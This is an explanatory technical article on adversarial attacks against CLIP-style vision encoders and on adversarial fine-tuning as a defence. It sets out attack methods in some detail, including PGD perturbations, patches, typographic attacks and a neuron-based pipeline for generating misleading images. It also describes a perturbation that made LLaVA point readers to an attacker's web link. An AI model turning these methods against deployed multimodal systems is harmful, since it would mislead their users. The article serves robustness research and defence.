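# Fine-tuning CLIP-style vision-language models on automatically extracted adversarial examples

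## CLIP, adversarial examples and adversarial training

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network, published by OpenAI in early 2021, that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Like other deep networks, it makes errors that no person would make, and an attacker can cause them deliberately. An adversarial example is an input made or chosen to cause such an error. One possible repair is adversarial fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the finished model further on adversarial examples paired with the right answers. Software can search for these examples automatically. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) generated misleading pictures from an analysis of CLIP's own neurons and proposed that a defender might fine-tune the model on them.

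### How CLIP classifies a picture

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. In the versions most relevant here, the image encoder is a vision transformer (ViT). It cuts the picture into square patches, processes them together with one extra token, and projects the final state of that token into the embedding space that images and texts share. Names such as ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 give the size of the network and the width of a patch in pixels. Later models with the same design, such as SigLIP, also count as CLIP-style.

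CLIP compares an image with a caption by taking the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. This cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on about 400 million images with their captions. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes all N × N similarities between its images and its texts. Writing $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image i and text j, the loss is, in the notation of Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*,

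$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term is small when image i is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The second term compares caption i with the images in the same way. The temperature τ sets how sensitive the loss is to small differences in similarity. The method is called "contrastive" because a pair's score matters only relative to the scores of mismatched pairs in the batch.

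The same comparison can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per class, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP assigns the image to the class whose caption embedding is most similar to the image's. According to the notes in OpenAI's *CLIP* code repository, zero-shot CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

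That code multiplies each similarity by 100 (the logit scale, equal to 1/τ) and then applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into percentages. Suppose a photograph of a cat has similarity 0.27 to "A photo of a cat" and 0.24 to "A photo of a dog" (these similarities are invented). The scaled scores are 27 and 24, so the odds are e³, or about 20 to 1, and the output is about 95% cat and 5% dog. If the similarities shift to 0.25 and 0.27, the scores become 25 and 27, and the output is about 12% cat and 88% dog. An attacker only has to change which caption scores highest, and in this example shifts of 0.02 and 0.03 are enough. The percentages depend on the scale and on which captions are in the list, so they are a poor guide to how well an answer would withstand an attack.

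### Four kinds of adversarial input

A pixel perturbation changes many pixels by an amount too small to notice. It has an exact definition. For an image x with correct label y, an altered image z is adversarial if CLIP's top class for z differs from y and if

$$\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

which means that no colour value has moved by more than the budget ε. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows four levels up or down. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, give an example with LLaVA, a language model that receives pictures through CLIP's image encoder. Given a photograph of a busy city street, LLaVA described the people and the traffic. After a perturbation of at most 4/255 the street looked the same to a person, and LLaVA's output told the reader to visit a web link that the attacker had chosen.

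An adversarial patch completely replaces one region of an image and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised a sticker over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. The classifier VGG16 labelled their photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed sticker was placed next to the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. VGG16 is an older network with no text encoder, so this result illustrates the method but does not show how CLIP would respond.

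The typographic attack is more specific to CLIP and can be carried out with pen and paper. The Decoder reported that CLIP labels an apple as an iPod when a handwritten note reading "iPod" is placed on it. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had found that the model used written words to classify images, and he proposed the attack to Goh, Olah and colleagues, who published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). OpenAI attributes the effect to neurons in CLIP that respond to a concept in any form. One "finance" neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", so writing dollar signs over a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

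A semantic adversarial image is an unaltered, ordinary-looking picture whose content makes the model more likely to choose the wrong class. In the example that Gandelsman and colleagues use to explain their method, CLIP's neurons tie the concept "elephant" to "dog". CLIP may then classify a picture of a cat and an elephant as "dog", although it shows no dog and the cat is in plain view.

The budget ε applies only to pixel perturbations. A small enough change cannot turn a cat into a dog, so the correct label of the altered image is known in advance. A newly generated image has no original to measure a distance from, and the generator may have left out the cat or drawn an actual dog, so a person has to check that the label is correct.

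### Threat models

Whether a defence works depends on what the attacker can do, so a claim of robustness means little unless the attacker's abilities are stated. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends a threat model that states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer or, in a targeted attack, one particular wrong answer, as with the web link above. Capabilities cover what the attacker may alter and how much, for example every pixel by up to 4/255. Stating these limits makes the claim testable. If a model is claimed to be robust up to 4/255, a successful attack at 8/255 is useful to know about but does not refute the claim.

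NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. The white-box case is realistic for CLIP because OpenAI released model weights, so anyone can compute gradients.

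An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against the defended model. Carlini and colleagues think defences should be judged by this test, and consider results against an attacker who is unaware of the defence to be of very limited use. Their standard example is gradient masking, where a defence distorts the gradients that an attack follows, so the usual attack fails and the model looks robust. The adversarial images still exist, and an attacker who knows about the masking can find them by using a different loss function or by querying the model and using only its outputs.

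In the same paper, Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the small-perturbation threat model, which most of the field uses, is highly limited and matches real threats poorly. They defend it as a minimum test because a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, although passing does not imply resistance to those attacks. This seems a reasonable case for studying pixel perturbations first, but it gives no reason to expect that a defence against them will also stop a typographic attack such as the iPod note.

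### Adversarial training and PGD

The usual defence is to put the attack inside the training process. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its label, L for the loss (large when the answer is badly wrong) and S for the set of perturbations the threat model allows. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation δ in S that maximizes the loss. The outer step then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. If the loss were small for every δ in S, no permitted attack could succeed.

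Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it:

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values. Its sign gives, for each value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in that direction.
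4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to the edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and keep the result.

With a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, PGD can raise a colour value from 120 to 124 in four steps, and a fifth step upwards would have no effect. For CLIP, the loss is normally computed from the similarities between the image and the class captions, so PGD moves the image embedding away from the right caption and towards a wrong one.

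To check whether PGD misses much worse perturbations, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The evidence comes from two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (ten classes), and concerns only perturbations inside S. Against the strongest white-box attacks they tried, their trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Against weaker attacks without direct access to the network, accuracy was above 95% and 64%, respectively. Larger networks did better, apparently because a boundary that withstands attack is more complicated than one that only separates clean images.

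Xing and colleagues note that adversarial training remains the standard way to build a robust model from scratch. Adversarial fine-tuning applies the same two steps, generating adversarial examples and training on them, to a pretrained model. TeCoA and FARE, its best-known forms for CLIP, both use PGD to generate the examples.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is the share that stays correct under a stated attack. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, give both for CLIP ViT-B/32 under ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255, a single level per colour value:

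| Test set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds (OxfordPet) | 87.4% | 1.0% |
| Dishes (Food101) | 83.9% | 0.7% |
| Car models (StanfordCars) | 52.0% | 0.0% |
| General objects (Caltech101) | 85.7% | 14.7% |

The images in this test have 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers, and the attacker may change all of them slightly at once. Adversarial fine-tuning recovers part of the accuracy lost under attack but lowers accuracy on clean images. On the pet breeds, the FARE version of the model reached 31.1% robust accuracy, while its clean accuracy fell to 79.4%.

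Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack can only lower it. It has no direct counterpart for semantic adversarial images. For those, researchers usually measure the share of generated images that fool the model, which depends on the generator as well as the model.

### Why the encoder matters beyond classification

Many large vision-language models (LVLMs), which take in images and answer in text, process the images with a CLIP-style encoder. LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo use the frozen encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14. Some newer models also use CLIP-style encoders. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that its developers initialised from published SigLIP-2 weights and then trained further, and *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 has a SigLIP-style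 encoder. Other models use different encoders. The same paper lists InternViT for InternVL3.5, and *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-VL as having its own vision transformer.

In a multimodal large language model, the language model receives only the visual information that the encoder passes on. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this premise and compares 70 encoders across 210 such models. The encoder's errors also reach the language model. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 with pixel perturbations, its score on VQAv2, a test of questions about pictures, fell from 74.5 to 2.9 at a budget of 2/255 and to zero at 4/255. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) studied typographic attacks in *SCAM*, using 1,162 photographs of objects with misleading words. They found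 that large vision-language models were especially prone to error when their encoder was vulnerable, though a larger language model reduced the damage. If the encoder is frozen, a repaired one can replace it without changes to the rest of the system, provided the new embeddings remain close to the old.

### The loop

Training on automatically extracted examples has four stages. First, software extracts inputs that the model gets wrong. A person or program then checks that each input matches its label. Next, the developer fine-tunes the model on the inputs with their correct labels. Finally, the software repeats the search on the fine-tuned model.

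Adversarial training with pixel perturbations can generate new examples as the model trains. PGD attacks each batch using the current weights, and the limit on perturbation size replaces a manual check of the images. Semantic adversarial images are slower and more expensive to produce. The pipeline of Gandelsman and colleagues needs a language model to write scene descriptions, an image generator to draw them, and a person to discard the pictures that came out wrong. These pictures exploit the weaknesses of the original weights, and fine-tuning on them may create different weaknesses. Only a new search on the fine-tuned model can reveal those, so testing on more pictures from the original collection is not enough. Gandelsman and colleagues extracted and checked the images but left the training and the second search to future work.

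## Extracting adversarial images from CLIP's own neurons

The pipeline of Gandelsman and colleagues covers the first two stages of the loop, extraction and checking, for semantic adversarial images. It relies on a method for describing in words what a single neuron adds to the image embedding, and most of the paper is about this method. The main experiments used OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32.

### What a neuron adds to the embedding

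A vision transformer represents each image patch by a vector, called a token, and uses an extra token, the class token, to produce the embedding. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies the token by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A neuron is one of the values between the two matrices. The attention heads and the MLP both add their output to the token, so a token is a running sum of the layers' contributions. ViT-B/32 has 12 layers with about 3,000 neurons each.

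If neuron n in layer l has activation p on some token, it adds p·w to that token, where w is a fixed vector learned in training. This addition can reach the embedding by several routes.

A neuron's direct effect is what it adds to the class token, carried straight to the output. In CLIP, this effect hardly changes between images, so it is little help in identifying what the neuron responds to.

A neuron's indirect effect includes its influence on the output through every path in the network. To measure it, an analyst replaces the neuron's activation with its average, runs the rest of the network and records how the output changes. An important neuron can appear to have no effect in this test, because many neurons encode the same concept and later layers often make up for a missing contribution, a behaviour known as self-repair.

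Gandelsman and colleagues measure something in between, which they call the second-order effect. The neuron writes to a token, an attention head in a later layer carries that contribution to the class token, and from there it goes directly to the output. For an image I, the effect of neuron n in layer l is

$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\,\sum_{h}\Big[\sum_{i} a_i^{l',h}(I)\,p_i^{l,n}(I)\Big]\;P\,W^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}$$

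The outer sums run over the later layers l′ and the attention heads h in each of them. The sum in brackets runs over the tokens i (the class token and the patches). Each term is the neuron's activation p at that token times the attention weight a, which is the share of its attention that head h gives to the token. The bracket is therefore a single number that depends on the image. The rest of the formula is the neuron's output vector w, multiplied by the head's matrix W and then by the projection P into the embedding space. The resulting vector depends only on the model's weights. The formula leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step inside the network, but the experiments include a correction for it.

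A neuron's effect is represented as a vector in the space that images and texts share, so an analyst can compare it with the embedding of any word.

To compare the two measures, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the effects of all layer 9 neurons with their averages over a set of images. ImageNet accuracy fell to 52.3% when they averaged the indirect effects and to 29.6% when they averaged the second-order effects. A single direction accounted for 11.0% of the variation in the indirect effects and 48.2% of the variation in the second-order effects. The accuracy figures are not quite comparable, because averaging a second-order effect changes a term in the final sum, where no later layer can compensate for it. This exposes a role that self-repair would hide, but it does not predict how the model would behave if someone removed those neurons.

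### Which layers, which images, which direction

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the neurons' second-order effects with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet training images, then measured zero-shot accuracy on held-out images. Accuracy fell most when they did this in layers 8 to 10. These layers come just before the attention layers that contribute most to the output (9 to 11), which makes sense if the neurons affect the output through later attention heads.

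Each neuron has a large second-order effect on less than 2% of images. Replacing the effect with its average on all the other images left accuracy almost unchanged, while doing so only on the 100 images where the effect was largest lowered it markedly.

The effects also point in nearly the same direction each time. The formula does not guarantee this, because every head multiplies w by its own matrix, and the direction could shift as different heads attend to the token. In practice, Gandelsman and colleagues could replace each effect with

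$$\phi_n^l(I)\approx x_n^l(I)\,r_n^l+b_n^l$$

and lose almost no accuracy. Here r is the neuron's fixed direction, x is a number that depends on the image, and b is the neuron's average effect. They obtained r as the first principal component of the neuron's largest effects, meaning the direction along which those effects vary most. Since one direction accounts for only about half of the variation in layer 9, "nearly one-directional" holds for ImageNet classification and perhaps not for every use of the embedding.

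A larger model, ViT-L/14 trained on the public LAION dataset, had the same properties, although its second-order effects were weaker and more spread out over the layers. The finding does not hold for CLIP versions with a ResNet image encoder. When Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, approximated each last-layer neuron of CLIP RN50x16 by one direction, ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. With four directions per neuron, it fell only to 70.0%. One direction was enough only when they treated each pair of a neuron and an attention head separately. An attack on a ResNet version would therefore probably have to start from those pairs.

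### Describing a neuron in words

Because r lies in the same space as the text embeddings, it can be written approximately as a weighted sum of a few of them:

$$r_n^l\approx\sum_{j}\gamma_j^{l,n}\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

M_text(t) is the embedding that CLIP's text encoder gives to text t, and the weights γ are zero for all but m texts. Gandelsman and colleagues chose these texts with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm. It picks the text that best matches the direction, fits its weight, and then repeatedly adds the text that best matches what remains of the direction, refitting all the weights after each choice. A weight can be negative, in which case the neuron's direction points away from that text.

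The texts came from one of three pools: the 10,000 most common English words, the 30,000 most common, or about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes. With 128 texts per neuron, the reconstructed directions gave nearly the original accuracy. With few texts per neuron, full descriptions did better than single words, which the attack uses, but the gap vanished as the number of texts grew.

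Some of the resulting lists are easy to interpret. The strongest words for neuron 4 are "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", where "closings" presumably comes from schools closing in bad weather. Other lists combine unrelated things. The strongest words for neuron 2914 are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images with the largest effects for this neuron show both cars and boats. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

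The attack exploits the fact that a neuron has only one output direction, even when several concepts can activate it. A yacht that activates neuron 2914 therefore also moves the image embedding a little towards "cabriolet". OpenAI's "finance" neuron, which links dollar signs with piggy banks, has the same weakness. Gandelsman and colleagues automated the search for such links, so that it works for any pair of classes the attacker names.

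A list of 128 words will contain some that only improve the fit, so the evidence supports the list as a whole better than any single word in it. Two other experiments suggest that the descriptions are meaningful. For several test images, Gandelsman and colleagues took the neurons with unusually large effects (29 to 59 in layer 9) and added up their word weights. The top words matched the objects and places in the pictures. They also used the neurons most aligned with a class name to mark which pixels belong to the object. On a standard segmentation test, this labelled 78.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5% for their earlier method based on attention heads.

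### Scoring words for a pair of classes

An attack starts with a true class, which the picture will show, and a wrong class, which CLIP should report. The direction that separates them is

$$v=M_{\text{text}}(\text{wrong class})-M_{\text{text}}(\text{true class})$$

With both text embeddings scaled to the same length, CLIP chooses the wrong class exactly when the dot product of the image embedding and v is positive. Anything that increases this dot product therefore helps the attacker.

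The pipeline selects the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions have the largest dot product with v, ignoring the sign. It then gives every word j in the pool a contribution score:

$$w_j=\sum_{n\in\mathcal{N}}\gamma_j^{l,n}\,\langle v,r_n^l\rangle$$

The score is a sum over the set of selected neurons, 𝒩. Each neuron contributes the weight of the word in its description multiplied by how far the neuron pushes towards the wrong class.

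In this example with invented numbers, the true class is "cat" and the wrong class is "dog". Neuron A pushes towards "dog", with a dot product of 0.30, and neuron B pushes towards "cat", with a dot product of −0.20.

| Word | Weight in neuron A | Weight in neuron B | Contribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| elephant | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1.2 × 0.30 + (−0.5) × (−0.20) = 0.46 |
| umbrella | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.9 × (−0.20) = 0.06 |
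| sofa | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 × (−0.20) = −0.22 |

"Elephant" gets the highest score because it has a large weight in the neuron that favours "dog" and a negative weight in the one that favours "cat". "Umbrella" has large weights in both neurons, but they nearly cancel. A sofa in the picture would make the right answer more likely, so it doesn't help the attacker.

A word can score highly even if its embedding is not particularly close to "dog", as long as it shares an important neuron with "dog". The method therefore differs from looking up the words most similar to the wrong class.

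The score is still a prediction about pictures, based on text directions. It depends on a drawn elephant activating neuron A and on the other neurons behaving as they do on ordinary images. Gandelsman and colleagues point out that neurons can interfere with one another, so a neuron with the desired effect may stay inactive when another neuron is pushing the representation towards a different concept. Their analysis also ignores how neurons affect attention patterns.

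### From words to pictures

The pipeline drops synonyms of the wrong class from the list, using an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. It then gives the 25 highest-scoring words to the language model LLaMA3 and prompts it to write 50 short image descriptions. Each description must name the true class, must not name the wrong class or a synonym of it, and should use as many of the listed words as possible and almost no others. The descriptions should also contain things that an image generator can draw. If "Paris" is on the list, for instance, the description should mention the Eiffel Tower rather than just say "in Paris".

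Gandelsman and colleagues removed descriptions that contained the forbidden class name and picked ten of the rest at random. They used the image generator DeepFloyd IF to make ten pictures for each description, or 100 per run. They then checked the pictures by hand and discarded any that showed the wrong class or left out the true one.

This is a white-box attack because the attacker needs CLIP's weights to find the words. The later steps do not use the model, so the attack never adjusts a picture based on CLIP's output. Even a low success rate would be enough for an attacker who kept generating pictures until one worked.

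### How often the pictures fooled CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues tested five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For each pair, they ran the whole process three times and counted how many of the 100 pictures CLIP assigned to the wrong class instead of the true one.

They compared this with three baselines. One took its words from 100 random neurons. Another used the same procedure but described each neuron by its indirect effect. The third gave the language model the words whose embeddings were most similar to v, without using neurons. The table gives the average number of successes per 100 pictures, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

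| True class → wrong class | Second-order effects | Similar words | Indirect effects | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 ± 0.5 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 6.3 ± 4.8 | 0.3 ± 0.5 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 ± 4.5 | 5.0 ± 2.9 | 1.0 ± 1.4 | 0.3 ± 0.5 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 ± 4.5 | 1.3 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.3 ± 1.9 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 ± 1.9 | 1.0 ± 1.4 | 2.8 ± 3.7 | 1.0 ± 1.4 |

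The second-order method did best on every pair. Averaged over the five pairs, 9.7% of its pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 2.1% for similar words, 2.0% for indirect effects and 0.6% for random neurons. The low rate for random neurons shows that CLIP rarely misclassifies a generated picture merely because it is cluttered or artificial. The advantage is clear for dog → deer and for ship → truck, where no baseline succeeded. For bird → frog, the gap between 8.0% and 5.0% is smaller than the spread between runs, and three runs are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

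Heat maps of the successful pictures support the intended explanation. The added objects contributed most to the wrong answer, and the object of the true class contributed least. The paper also shows pictures for traffic signs, including some that make CLIP confuse a stop sign with a yield sign, but gives no success rates for these.

CLIP had to choose between only two captions, so an error in this test does not imply an error when it can choose among a thousand classes. For a picture of a cat and an elephant, for example, CLIP might well have chosen "elephant" if that had been a third option, and it would have been correct. However, the counts are out of all 100 generated pictures, so the success rate among valid pictures is higher wherever the manual check removed some.

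Part of the low yield comes from the generators. LLaMA3 sometimes failed to fit many of the words into a coherent sentence, left out the true class, or mentioned the wrong one. DeepFloyd IF sometimes dropped important elements of a description. Gandelsman and colleagues expected better generators to raise the success rate. Current models follow such instructions far more reliably, so a repeat would probably produce fewer unusable images. It is less clear that it would fool CLIP more often, since a better generator would also draw the true class more clearly.

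### The proposal to fine-tune, and what followed

Gandelsman and colleagues discuss training on the generated images in two sentences of their section on possible harms. They warn that mass-produced adversarial images could damage systems that rely on neural networks, but add that a defender who extracts the images first can prepare and could "possibly, fine-tune the model on the generated images to avoid such attacks". They planned to investigate this in future work and did not specify a loss function, a number of images or a way to check that CLIP keeps its other abilities.

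Between 5.3 and 22.7 of every 100 generated pictures succeeded, so a defender who wanted 1,000 pictures that fool CLIP on one pair of classes would have to generate about 4,400 to 19,000, and someone would have to check them. CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of classes, and ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, has 999,000. The same word descriptions of the neurons work for every pair, since only v changes, and all the paper's experiments ran on a single A100 graphics processor. Generating and checking the pictures would probably take more work than analysing the neurons. Fine-tuning the image encoder would also change the neurons' directions, so the defender would have to recompute the descriptions before searching the fine-tuned model.

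As of November 2026, no published study appears to have carried out the proposal. The selected publications on Gandelsman's website include no title about it, but that list may omit some papers. An experiment may exist in a thesis, a code repository or a paper that uses other terms. The similarly named *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) generates adversarial examples using richer text descriptions, not an analysis of neurons.

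In follow-up work, Bu and Gandelsman used their combinations of neurons and attention heads to segment images and to track how a dataset's content changes over time. In a collection of car photographs, for example, the contributions tied to "yellow" and "convertible" rose and fell with the share of such cars each year. Bu and Gandelsman did not generate adversarial images or fine-tune the model.

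In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, including Gandelsman, tried to make CLIP ViT-B/32 more robust without retraining it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few "features" from a much larger set. Each feature tends to represent one concept, whereas a neuron mixes several. The researchers switched off the features behind particular errors while the model was running. Features also gave finer control than neurons. In a sample of a quarter of layer 11's neurons and features, adjusting single neurons could steer CLIP's output towards about 50 words in a 5,000-word vocabulary, while adjusting single features could steer it towards about 550. If features can separate "elephant" from "dog", a defender may be able to suppress the harmful link directly instead of training it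 away with thousands of pictures. This is a guess, because their tests did not include semantic adversarial images of this kind.

*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) seems to come closest to the full sequence. Dreyer and colleagues also searched CLIP's internal components for misleading associations, using sparse autoencoders, and found more than 220 failure cases across several vision transformer versions. They then repaired one error in a medical application, a linear classifier they had trained to recognise melanoma from the embeddings of WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model for skin images. Their analysis showed that the classifier had learned to associate a red tint with harmless lesions. Adding red to the test images had lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%.

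To repair the classifier, Dreyer and colleagues retrained it on embeddings with random amounts of the "red hue" direction added, so that the tint no longer predicted the label. Adding red to the images then lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 before. They retrained only the linear classifier, not CLIP's image encoder. Because they altered embeddings rather than pictures, they did not need an image generator or a manual check of its output.

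## Other automatic ways to find inputs that fool the model

The pipeline of Gandelsman and colleagues needs CLIP's weights, generates pictures and relies on a person to discard the bad ones. Other searches use gradients or only the model's answers, and some return existing photographs, sentences or questions. They also differ in how carefully anyone checked that the returned cases are real errors, which matters because fine-tuning on a wrongly labelled case trains the model towards a wrong answer. Three of the six methods below (feature-level attacks, NatADiff and SNAFUE) targeted ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so their success rates do not carry over to CLIP.

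### Generating images by following gradients

PGD changes pixels directly, and the result usually looks like noise. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, instead changed the internal values of an image generator, BigGAN. Small changes to these values alter shapes, colours and objects in the generated picture. The target was ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier with no text encoder. The attack looks for a change δ to the generator's values that solves

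$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\Big]$$

Here A(x, δ, t, l) is a source image x with the generated patch δ pasted in at location l after a transformation t, such as resizing. C is the classifier, and L is small when C predicts the target class. The average runs over many images, positions and transformations, so the patch has to work in pictures the attacker has not seen. The patch may cover one sixteenth of the image.

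The term L_reg discourages noisy textures. It can also include three "disguise" terms, which favour a patch that looks realistic, clearly resembles some class and does not resemble the target class. Without the last term, the attack could produce a picture of the target object, and the classifier's answer would be partly justified.

The patches also worked when printed, though inconsistently. Casper and colleagues printed the best ten of 100 patches and photographed each next to nine different objects. The classifier's average confidence in the target class was 31%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

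A synthetic patch may fool the classifier through a hidden pattern rather than the object a person sees in it. To test this, Casper and colleagues used "copy/paste" attacks, which insert one natural image into another. The patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles, which suggested trying a traffic light. Pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee changed the classifier's output from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%. The paper's main copy/paste examples show each attack on the six images, out of 50, where it had the largest effect, so they confirm that the association exists but not that it often causes errors.

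Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, generated whole scenes with Stable Diffusion 1.5. This is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. At each step, NatADiff changes the model's estimate of the noise to

$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon+(1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_{\text{true}}+\mu\,\rho\,v_{\text{both}}-s\,\beta\,g$$

The first term, ε, is the estimate without a prompt. The vectors v_true and v_both are the changes in that estimate when the prompt names the true class and both classes, respectively. The gradient g points towards pictures that the classifier would assign to the wrong class, and β is the current noise level. The weights ω, ρ and s set the strength of each influence, and μ sets how far the picture moves from the true class towards a mixture of the two. Collins and colleagues kept μ at 0.2 because larger values sometimes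 produced pictures of the wrong class.

The gradient could still add an invisible pixel perturbation to an otherwise normal picture. To prevent this, NatADiff averages the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the picture. The transformations usually destroy a perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions but leave visible objects recognizable.

CLIP has only a minor role in this method. In one setting, its text encoder chooses which wrong class to use by finding the class name most similar to the true one. With that setting and gradients from ResNet-50, 99.3% of the images fooled ResNet-50, and 45% to 72% fooled each of eight other classifiers. Two of the eight were adversarially trained, and they failed on 65% and 67% of the images. PGD images fooled ResNet-50 just as often, but they fooled the other classifiers only 4% to 12% of the time, barely more than unaltered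 photographs did.

Some of this transfer may come from the image generator rather than the attack. An earlier diffusion attack fooled the eight other classifiers 30% to 44% of the time, even though its images hardly differ from unguided ones. Stable Diffusion's ordinary images may therefore cause many errors without any attack, and the comparison with real photographs probably overstates NatADiff's contribution.

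Collins and colleagues also checked the labels by showing 60 images to each of 22 people, using only 148 classes that are easy to recognise. The participants saw the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. If these images were used for training, about one in eleven would have a doubtful label, and probably more for classes such as dog breeds. Each image took 103 seconds to generate, compared with 0.3 seconds for PGD, so generating 10,000 would take one graphics card about 12 days.

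### Searching existing images

In the copy/paste attacks of 2021, a person had to look at the synthetic patches and guess which natural object might have the same effect. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated this step. Their method is called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), and its target was ResNet18, another ImageNet classifier. It has four steps:

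1. Optimise 30 synthetic patches for the chosen pair of classes and keep the ten strongest.
2. Run these patches and 265,457 candidate images, nearly all of them natural, through the classifier, and record the activations in its second-to-last layer.
3. Select the 300 candidates whose activations are most similar to those of a synthetic patch, leaving out any for which the target class is among the classifier's top ten guesses.
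4. Paste each one at random positions into 50 pictures of the source class, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target class the most.

Researchers had previously published nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers, and SNAFUE found working patches for all nine pairs of classes. It also found new associations. For example, pasting a cat onto an envelope tends to make the classifier label the image a carton.

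In a broader search, Casper and colleagues paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes that the network most often confused with it. Of SNAFUE's 50,000 natural patches, 6.9% succeeded at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from photographs of the target class and selected in the same way. SNAFUE did much worse on unrelated classes. When the source was an item of clothing and the target a traffic-related object, only one patch in 1,000 succeeded at least half the time.

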